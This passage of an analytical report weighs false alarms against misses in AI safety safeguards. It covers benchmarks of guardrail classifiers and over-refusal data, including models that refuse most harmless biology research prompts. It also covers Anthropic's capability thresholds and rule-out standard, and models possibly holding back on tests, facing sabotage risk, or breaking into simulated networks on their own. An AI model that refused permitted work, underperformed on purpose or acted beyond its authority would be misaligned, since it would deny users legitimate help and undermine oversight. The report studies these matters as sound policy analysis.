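| OpenAI moderation | 0.896 | 19% | 0.835 | 72% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.938 | 12% | 0.922 | 86% |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 15% | 0.904 | 82% |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 6% | 0.897 | 81% |

Azure raised no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. It probably flagged so little partly because its four severity categories don't include crimes such as fraud. Bedrock looks good here, but its score of 0.112 on ordinary role-play prompts would mean it flagged 94% of them. Enkrypt's product got a perfect score on a set of long jailbreaks that the company's own researchers put together. No competitor scored above 0.84 on that set.

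Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms than OpenAI's filter and also caught more, so a customer could have reduced both errors by switching to it. However, it took about 1.5 seconds per prompt instead of 0.26. The tradeoff between the two errors is clearer within a single product. More detailed moderation instructions raised GPT-4o's catch rate from about 89% to 95% and its false alarm rate from about 5% to 7%.

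The newest comparisons are broader. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guardrails, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. The best caught 93% to 96% of harmful content with few false alarms, and specialized filters matched general-purpose models while running about five times faster. But the test left out borderline content and used only 300 harmless prompts. A filter that flagged none of the 300 could still wrongly flag about 1% of harmless requests, or 10,000 per million.

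Results also vary widely with the test set. In *Safety-Flag*, Google's open filter ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4% of safe ones. In *TRACE* (2026), which covers 18 guardrails, ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses. On the medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of ShieldGemma caught over 98% of harmful queries with 1.3% false alarms, while OpenAI's endpoint caught only 46% with almost no false alarms. These tests used different versions of ShieldGemma, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a customer can't safely assume that either error rate on a leaderboard will hold for their own users.

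### Whether the tradeoff has eased

The tradeoff between false alarms and misses has weakened a lot when one model is compared with another. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. A strict tradeoff would make the correlation strongly negative. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

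The contrast with OR-Bench's 0.89 makes the change look larger than it is. Cui and colleagues counted how often models refused toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted how often the answers were unsafe, so a model that answers a toxic prompt harmlessly scores better in the newer study. The two studies also tested different models, and the two language models that graded the answers in the newer study often disagreed about which were harmful.

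*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a similar pattern among 72 models that gave instructions to a simulated care robot. Over-refusal averaged 11.9% and had no significant correlation with safety violations. But within families of consistently safe models, the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions. This would fit the detection curve if families differ in how well they distinguish safe from unsafe instructions, while versions within a family differ mainly in where their developers set the threshold. A customer who adjusts one filter also changes only the threshold, so reducing one kind of error still increases the other.

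Some of the most capable models still refuse many biology requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested each model five times on 12 harmless research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of the 60 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25. Wording had an even larger effect on some models. Across the whole test, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of prompts in the standard framing and 86.7% in one alternative, so a customer could drastically change the balance between false alarms and misses without changing the safety settings.

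## Dangerous-capability cutoffs and the "cannot rule out" rule

A refusal classifier screens one request at a time, but the decision to install a strict one affects every user. The developer first has to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need it. Leading developers base that decision on capability thresholds, which they write down in advance and test new models against.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 adds constitutional classifiers and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

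### From a test score to a safeguard

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, so developers estimate it instead. The estimate depends on a series of choices, each of which can make either false alarms or misses more likely.

| Link | Adds false alarms | Adds misses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who might do harm, and how) | Including far-fetched attackers | Leaving out a real route to harm |
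| Capability threshold | Counting slight help | Counting only decisive help |
| Proxy tests | Written tasks that are easier than the real work | Testing a model that holds back |
| Score that triggers concern | A low score | A high score |
| Safety buffer | A wide one | A narrow one, or none |
| Officials' judgement | Acting on one worrying result | Waiting until the results agree |

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes the threat behind ASL-3 as people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who want to build a weapon. It focused on biology, especially pandemics. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' testing bodies. If a threat model leaves out a route to harm, nobody tests for it, so the only possible error on that route is a miss.

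The capability threshold was the ability to "significantly help" such people obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic measures the help against the tools available in 2023. Because that date is fixed, the threshold gets stricter over time, and a new model can cross it by giving help that people could already get from last year's models.

A poor score on a proxy test is more informative than a good one. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and argued that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little danger, while a good score is highly ambiguous. A model can answer hard virology questions and still be little use to someone with no lab experience.

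A model can also look weaker than it is, for example because its safety training makes it refuse test questions. To avoid such misses, Anthropic tests versions without the safety training where it can, allows several attempts at some tasks, and gives its decision-makers the highest score that any version reached during training. These precautions add false alarms, and so does running many tests. If seven independent tests each wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, a developer that acted on any flag would put heavy safeguards on 52% of its safe models.

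The score that triggers concern should be lower than the score a dangerous model would get. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 critique of the company's policy, a member of Anthropic's staff said the company called the first score the "yellow line" and the capability threshold itself the "red line". Another commenter showed why the gap matters, using one of Anthropic's early thresholds, which was passing more than 50% of a certain class of long software tasks. The company tested for it with five tasks. A model that can pass half of all such tasks will pass two or fewer of the five half the time, and a yellow line at 50% would miss it whenever that happened.

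A safety buffer allows for models improving between tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used effective compute, which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic aimed to trigger the alarm at a sixth of the dangerous level and to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. If a model was just under the alarm threshold, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level. In exchange, Anthropic accepted a false alarm for every model between the alarm threshold and the dangerous level.

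Anthropic kept the sixfold buffer for a year. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. The new version of the policy replaced the number with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's system card distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it is above. Rule-in tests are harder to build because they usually need a trial with human participants. Many models will fall in between, so the important choice is how to treat them.

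Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) adopted a rule-out standard. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. The case had to cover the likely threats, present strong test evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, show that realistic attackers couldn't draw more capability out of it, and forecast its improvement. If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

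This rule treats a miss as much worse than a false alarm. Suppose "ruled in" means being 95% sure that a model is over the threshold, and "ruled out" means being 95% sure that it is under. A developer that adds safeguards only after ruling danger in acts once the probability of danger reaches 95%, which implies that a miss is one-nineteenth as bad as a false alarm. If it instead adds them unless it has ruled danger out, it acts at 5%, which implies that a miss is 19 times as bad. Reversing the burden of proof therefore changes the implied ratio by a factor of 361, even though the tests stay the same. Version 2.2 sets no probability for ruling out danger, so the real ratio is unknown. Anthropic did expect false alarms, since it warned in a footnote that there may be a long period when it can't rule out the risk even though models aren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

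### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first used the rule to raise its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to a control group | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant extra risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
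| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered as well as experts or better | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

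Opus 4's ratio of 2.53× was below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. That caution was reasonable because the groups were small and both averages had a margin of 13 points. The true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, although it would reach those extremes only if both averages were off by the full 13 points in opposite directions.

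The upper threshold was probably unreachable. Epoch AI points out that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%, and asks whether scores could exceed 100%. If they couldn't, no result could have ruled the danger in. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also be unreachable if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since that would require a score of 105%. The 2.8× threshold corresponded to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. The ratio also depended on the control group's score. If that had been 20%, the same plans written with Opus 4 would have come out at 3.15×, above the threshold.

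The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. Opus 4 matched or beat humans on three of four sets of laboratory questions, but Anthropic's threshold required all four. On a test of virology questions with images, every model beat the experts' average of 22.1%, including the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, so beating that average didn't help to distinguish one model from the next.

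Sonnet 4 shows how much of the decision was judgement. On both virology tasks it scored between the rule-out and rule-in lines, where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic replied that the model was still below the rule-in line, and concluded from all the evidence that the danger had been ruled out. The planning trial and the specialists' findings support that conclusion, but a strict reading of "rule out" would have put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 as well, at least until further tests.

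Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. The company's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report, and a separate internal team criticized it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, also received the results.

Anthropic made part of the decision before it had the results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model more heavily, even if it hadn't yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them in real use. Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards were therefore partly practice, and would have been useful even if the model didn't need them. This makes it hard to infer from the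 decision how much worse Anthropic considered a miss than a false alarm.

Outsiders could check little of this. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible without providing strong evidence for it. It also complained that nobody outside could tell where the 2.8× and 5× lines came from. Still, other companies had published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for the other six. (Epoch AI mentions an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.)

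### What a false alarm cost

If Opus 4 was in fact below the threshold, unnecessary protections blocked legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic called such errors inevitable and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but its discussion of them in the activation report gives no rate. Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in a test reported in the system card, a lower rate than either Sonnet model. But that test covers subjects such as storing ammunition and recognizing forced labour, and it apparently measured the model without the new classifiers, so it is weak evidence of how often biologists were wrongly blocked.

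Anthropic paid for the extra computation, which it described as moderate, and for security. Its policy expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. The company would have needed much of that security for later models anyway, so the false alarm would have meant paying for it sooner than necessary.

Several features limited the burden of applying ASL-3 to Opus 4. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, vetted organizations could get exemptions, and anyone blocked by Opus 4 could still try Sonnet 4. Anthropic also reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that it didn't need ASL-3. Anthropic later said ASL-3 came at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", which leaves out the burden on users.

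A false alarm here does little harm, while a miss could lead to a pandemic, so the decision rule favours acting even when the probability of danger is low. The probability would have to be higher to justify a safeguard that kept a model off the market for a year.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on whether the precaution was a false alarm came nine months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone, on a core set of biology tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the set (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

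This makes it less likely that the models of the time could enable an amateur to make a weapon. It also fits the planning trial, in which every plan contained a critical error. But it doesn't settle whether Opus 4 was over the threshold.

So few people finished that the trial couldn't detect even a large effect. A standard calculation shows that the completion rate with AI might have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 times the rate without it. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

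The trial also tested a narrower scenario than the threshold covers. Anthropic's 2024 definition, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, assumes attackers with funding and up to a year. The participants had a few weeks over one summer and were presumably less motivated than a terrorist. Before the results came out, Epoch AI had warned that laboratory trials might underestimate the danger for reasons like these. They could also overestimate it, Epoch AI said, if the tasks are too simple or the organizers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get.

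A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a result should affect a decision. Suppose that in May 2025 Anthropic had put the chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold at 30%. Suppose also that a trial like this would find no significant difference 90% of the time if the model was under the threshold, and 40% of the time if it was over. A finding of no significant difference would lower that chance to 16%. Applying ASL-3 would still be right for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

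Even if a perfect trial later cleared Opus 4, that wouldn't make the decision a mistake. A doctor who orders biopsies for patients with a 20% risk of cancer expects four out of five to find no cancer. The decision should be judged by whether the chance of danger was high enough on the evidence available at the time, before the trial had started.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of that April, a model rates "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningfully more help towards creating a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 could. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence of this ability but would treat the model as High as a precaution. Much as Anthropic had done,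 OpenAI applied stronger safeguards without finding that the model was dangerous, and its own leadership made the final decision after advice from an internal safety group.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets a lower "alert threshold" to warn that a model may soon reach one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model hadn't reached the critical level, and responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards.

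Frequent false alarms are acceptable in an alert like this because each one leads only to some testing and preparation, which users don't notice. The low-compute first-stage probe in Anthropic's later classifiers can have many false alarms for the same reason. The disadvantage is that when an alert is right, the Gemini model that set it off can stay on sale with its existing safeguards while Google DeepMind investigates. Anthropic, by contrast, applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as soon as it found that it couldn't rule the danger out. If the Gemini model is already over the critical level and the tests have failed to show it, that is a miss.

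OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra rests on a different kind of evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no vulnerabilities, and both models did original security research to find a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

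This is close to ruling a danger in. The models had some advantages: nobody was defending the network, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. But breaking into a realistic network is nearly the same act as the crime the threshold covers, so cybersecurity testers can hope for a clear positive result. Answering virology questions is much further from releasing a virus, and an equally realistic test in biology would be unethical. A developer that waits for a clear positive there may not get one until after an attack.

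The same tests show how quickly models can cross a buffer. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the hardest network, but by December two models were succeeding on it every time. A developer that tests infrequently and uses a narrow buffer could go from a comfortable result to a dangerous model without seeing a borderline result in between.

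### How Anthropic changed its rule

In February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its biology testing. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. It had also supported a long, unnamed laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous too. Stronger models were available by the time such a study finished.

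Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published the same day, is a complete rewrite. It drops the old promise to treat a model as having crossed the threshold when that was uncertain. Instead, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list alone.

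The change makes little practical difference to the lower biology threshold, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic still commits to at least its ASL-3 protections at that threshold, whatever its competitors do. The recommendations for the industry also keep the burden of proof on the developer, who should make "a strong argument" that its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

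Version 3.0 comes closer to discussing the cost ratio than earlier versions did. Anthropic now has to publish regular Risk Reports that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may also argue that its own model's marginal risk is small because other companies' models are already out. Kaivanto and Steel make the same adjustment when they count only the harm a catch prevents. The adjustment is correct for one company taken alone, but if every company makes it, each can point to the others and none adds safeguards. As a partial check, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve any report that relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument.

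*Section 2*, by hugobowne, summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that Anthropic assessed under its new policy. According to the summary, the company now puts less emphasis on a yes-or-no verdict for each threshold and more on overall risk. This approach suits ambiguous evidence better, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has broken the policy, because checking whether it applied the safeguards that a threshold requires is much easier than checking whether it weighed the overall risk properly.

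### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns novel weapons. Under Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic changed the definition in Version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the new one. A model must now substitute for scarce human expertise, letting a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon's potential damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's or worse.

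Including less destructive weapons brings more models over the threshold, but requiring a model to substitute for a leading specialist excludes models that would only be a great help. Anthropic said it made both changes to match the threshold more closely to the threat it was worried about.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two weeks later. In the system card, it judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards, which is close to the wording of the February definition. Anthropic might still have put the model below the old threshold, which required a worse weapon, but the new definition made it easier to defend the judgment that the model had not crossed the threshold.

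The 2025 rule-out standard would instead have required Anthropic either to show that Mythos 5 was far enough below the threshold or to act as though the model had crossed it. A "much less clear" judgement might well have failed that test.

In practice the public got much of the protection anyway. For a model over the higher threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of biology, and Claude Fable 5's classifiers already covered almost all of it. The verdict matters more for the recommendations to the industry. These would probably call for protection against theft at the second-highest of the research organization RAND's five security levels, which is much more expensive than a broad filter.

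Anthropic has reached the same two conclusions about later models. It treated Claude Opus 5 as above the lower threshold and below the higher one, partly because the model was no more dangerous than Mythos 5. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again treated the lower threshold as met. It judged that Mythos 5.1 and, in November, Mythos 5.2 did not reach the higher threshold.

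Outside reviewers have reservations about the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the determination depends on exercises with human participants, and that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from the Opus 4.8 system card in May. These exercises are slow, and Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

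### The company draws its own line

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also propose changes to the thresholds, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected in 2024 that the procedure was little more than these two people deciding, and called for strong external audits. It also argued that the policy wouldn't work at a company that didn't take the risks seriously.

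Epoch AI adds that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding danger brings extra work and delay. The policy's history gives this objection some support. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after failing to test for it, gave up the rule-out promise when it became hard to keep, and redefined the higher biology threshold two weeks before releasing a model that came close to it.

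Each change also has an innocent explanation. Thresholds written in 2023 were guesses about models that didn't exist yet, and Anthropic found that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the critic who wrote it partly agreed, saying that promising particular safeguards years ahead would waste effort, but still wanted outside audits. Anthropic publishes every version of the policy with a list of changes, which lets outsiders notice the timing. The strongest evidence that the policy restrained the company is Opus 4, where Anthropic accepted burdens that its own planning trial, read literally, didn't require.

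These replies justify changing the thresholds, but not letting the company judge the result. Anthropic concedes much of the point in Version 3.0, which says that third parties would ideally decide which safety arguments are good enough. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Such a review is compulsory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could dramatically speed up research, so a close call on biology alone doesn't trigger one. The UK AI Security Institute's test of OpenAI's models is a better precedent because an outside body ran it and published a conclusion on the company's rating.

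### When every model meets the rule

A rule that requires safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out danger stops distinguishing between models if the developer can't rule out danger for any capable model. The rule then catches every dangerous model but also flags every harmless one, which puts it in the top right corner of the detection curve. Anthropic's models are close to this point on the lower biology threshold. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with basic training could misuse Mythos 5. The original question was still open after a year of further testing and much stronger models.

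A permanent alarm also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and other companies, but it admitted in February 2026 that its own uncertainty made a weak case for others to act.

One reply is that the rule had already served its purpose, which was to make Anthropic build safeguards before anyone had proved they were necessary. Those safeguards became cheaper and more accurate with use. Once they cost little, it makes sense to apply them to every capable model, since sorting the models would save almost nothing. The balance between false alarms and misses then depends on the classifier's cutoff, which Anthropic can adjust far more finely than a choice between two safety levels.

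That reply works only while the safeguards are easy to adopt, and the next set may not be. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that keeping that model at ASL-3 was "a non-trivial decision" for Anthropic, which was already preparing for ASL-4. In February 2026, before it had fully defined ASL-4, Anthropic said that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. In that case, a strict rule-out standard would have stopped it from releasing its best models while competitors released theirs.

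Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for models that can do AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than treat the model as over the threshold. The 2025 rule didn't offer this middle option. Publishing a report places no burden on users if the alarm is false, but if the danger is real, it protects people only to the extent that someone acts on it.

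## Proposals to state the ratio in numbers

Companies write their capability thresholds in phrases such as "significantly help", which don't specify how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that such phrases point to real dangers but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Some researchers have proposed stating the ratio as a number. Others would cap the probability of a harm or the rate of false alarms.

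### From a cost ratio to a number of tests

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur (July 2026), calculates how much a clean safety test is worth, meaning a test in which the model gives no harmful answer to any prompt. Kaur's "loss ratio", L, is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, which is the same as the cost ratio R.

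The derivation uses the odds of danger, which are the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. The decision rule is to release the model only if these odds are at most 1/L, or equivalently, if the probability that it is unsafe is at most 1/(1 + L).

A clean test lowers the odds, because a safe model is more likely to pass than an unsafe one. If the odds before the test are O, the clean result has to multiply them by no more than

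1/(L × O).

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds of danger (O = 1). The test then has to cut those odds to 1/100. If an unsafe model answers 1 prompt in 100 harmfully and a safe one 1 in 200, each harmless answer multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, and it takes 915 harmless answers in a row to reach 1/100.

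The table gives the number of clean answers needed, starting from even odds. The first two results columns are Kaur's, and the third extends them with the same formula.

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 138,145 |

If the harm is ten times rarer, the regulator needs ten times as many tests. The loss ratio matters much less, since raising it from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of tests by only half. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the regulator with a loss ratio of 100 would need 921,028 clean answers, far above the 100,000 that Kaur takes as a feasible maximum.

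The prior odds matter as much as L. If the regulator had started from odds of 1 to 100, the formula would give 1, and the model could be released without testing. A developer confident in its own model could therefore state a high L and still justify very little testing. Kaur asks laboratories to publish both L and the prior odds.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the trials as independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The regulator's 915 prompts would then be equivalent to about 269 independent ones, and the regulator would need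 roughly 3,100 prompts to match 915 independent ones.

The scoring rule also has to stay fixed, because the harm rate depends on what the rule counts as harmful. As with the rat livers, a strict grader will find a higher rate than a lenient one. If graders change the rule halfway through, there is no single harm rate to put into the formula.

The third assumption is that a "safe" model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. Kaur uses half because it is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. If a safe model never gave a harmful answer, 459 clean answers would be enough instead of 915. If it gave only a tenth fewer harmful answers than an unsafe model, the regulator would need about 4,560.

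The halved rate also fits badly with the decision rule, which assumes that releasing a safe model does no harm. If harm is proportional to the number of harmful answers, and an unsafe release does as much harm as 100 delays, then releasing the "safe" model, which gives half as many harmful answers, does as much harm as 50. The regulator should hold that model back too, whatever the test finds. Kaur's sample sizes are therefore more convincing as a measure of how much evidence a clean test provides than as a rule for releasing models.

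Even a large test with independent prompts covers only prompts similar to those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attacks don't look like ordinary queries either, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

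Kaur's paper concludes that experts who adapt their attack as they go can learn far more than they would from a fixed list of prompts. This conclusion favours the kind of work that security companies do, and Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of one. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, three independent failures would cut the odds of danger by a factor of more than 100. Achieving a hundredfold cut with clean prompts takes 92,097 of them at the lowest harm rate in the table. The success rates are only illustrative, and if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, the same cut would take twelve failures. Anyone can check this algebra, so the affiliation matters less than it would for a measured result. Finding the real success rates is harder, because it requires trying the attack on a model already known to be dangerous.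 According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack works on them.

### What 520 clean answers support

Kaur's formula can also be used in reverse, to find the loss ratios that a test result could justify. AdvBench, a common benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Under Kaur's assumptions, the table shows the highest L at which a developer could release a model after a clean run.

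| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Starting from even odds | Starting from odds of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 | 124 |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 9.2 |

A developer who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a delay could release the model in only one of these cases, where the harm rate is 1 in 100 and the developer was 90% sure before testing that the model was safe. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the clean run adds almost no evidence that the model is safe. So a company that cites a test of this size to justify releasing a model, when the harm is rare and catastrophic, is either relying on its earlier confidence or treating a miss as barely worse than a delay.

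Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real model. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold caps the probability of a stated harm. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

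In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) make the detailed case for using such limits in AI. One example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a set amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

A risk threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. If a company will release a model only when it adds less than a 0.01% chance of a biological attack, the company acts as if the attack would be about 10,000 times as bad as going without the model.

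Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds deal with harm directly, while capabilities are only a proxy for it. A model may have a dangerous ability that few attackers can use. Risk thresholds can also express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a larger biological risk. If the company fixes the number in advance, it can't look at an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It can still choose the cheapest way to stay under the limit.

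Whoever sets the limit has to make three normative tradeoffs, including how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of reducing a risk should count. For the first, maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and used company revenue to measure the benefits, but Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of the value of AI, such as basic scientific advances. For the second, many industries require companies to keep reducing risks in a middle band until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, which describes a ratio of cost to benefit without giving a number.

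The remaining tradeoff, "how to set the expected ratio of false negatives to false positives", arises because risk estimates are uncertain. Suppose the public would tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000, but estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. If the limit on the estimated risk is also 1 in 10,000, some models that pass will be ten times too dangerous. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would stop most of those, but it would also hold back many acceptable models. Koessler and colleagues want a wider margin for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry goes further, requiring an accident that kills 100 people to be 100 times less likely than one that kills ten.

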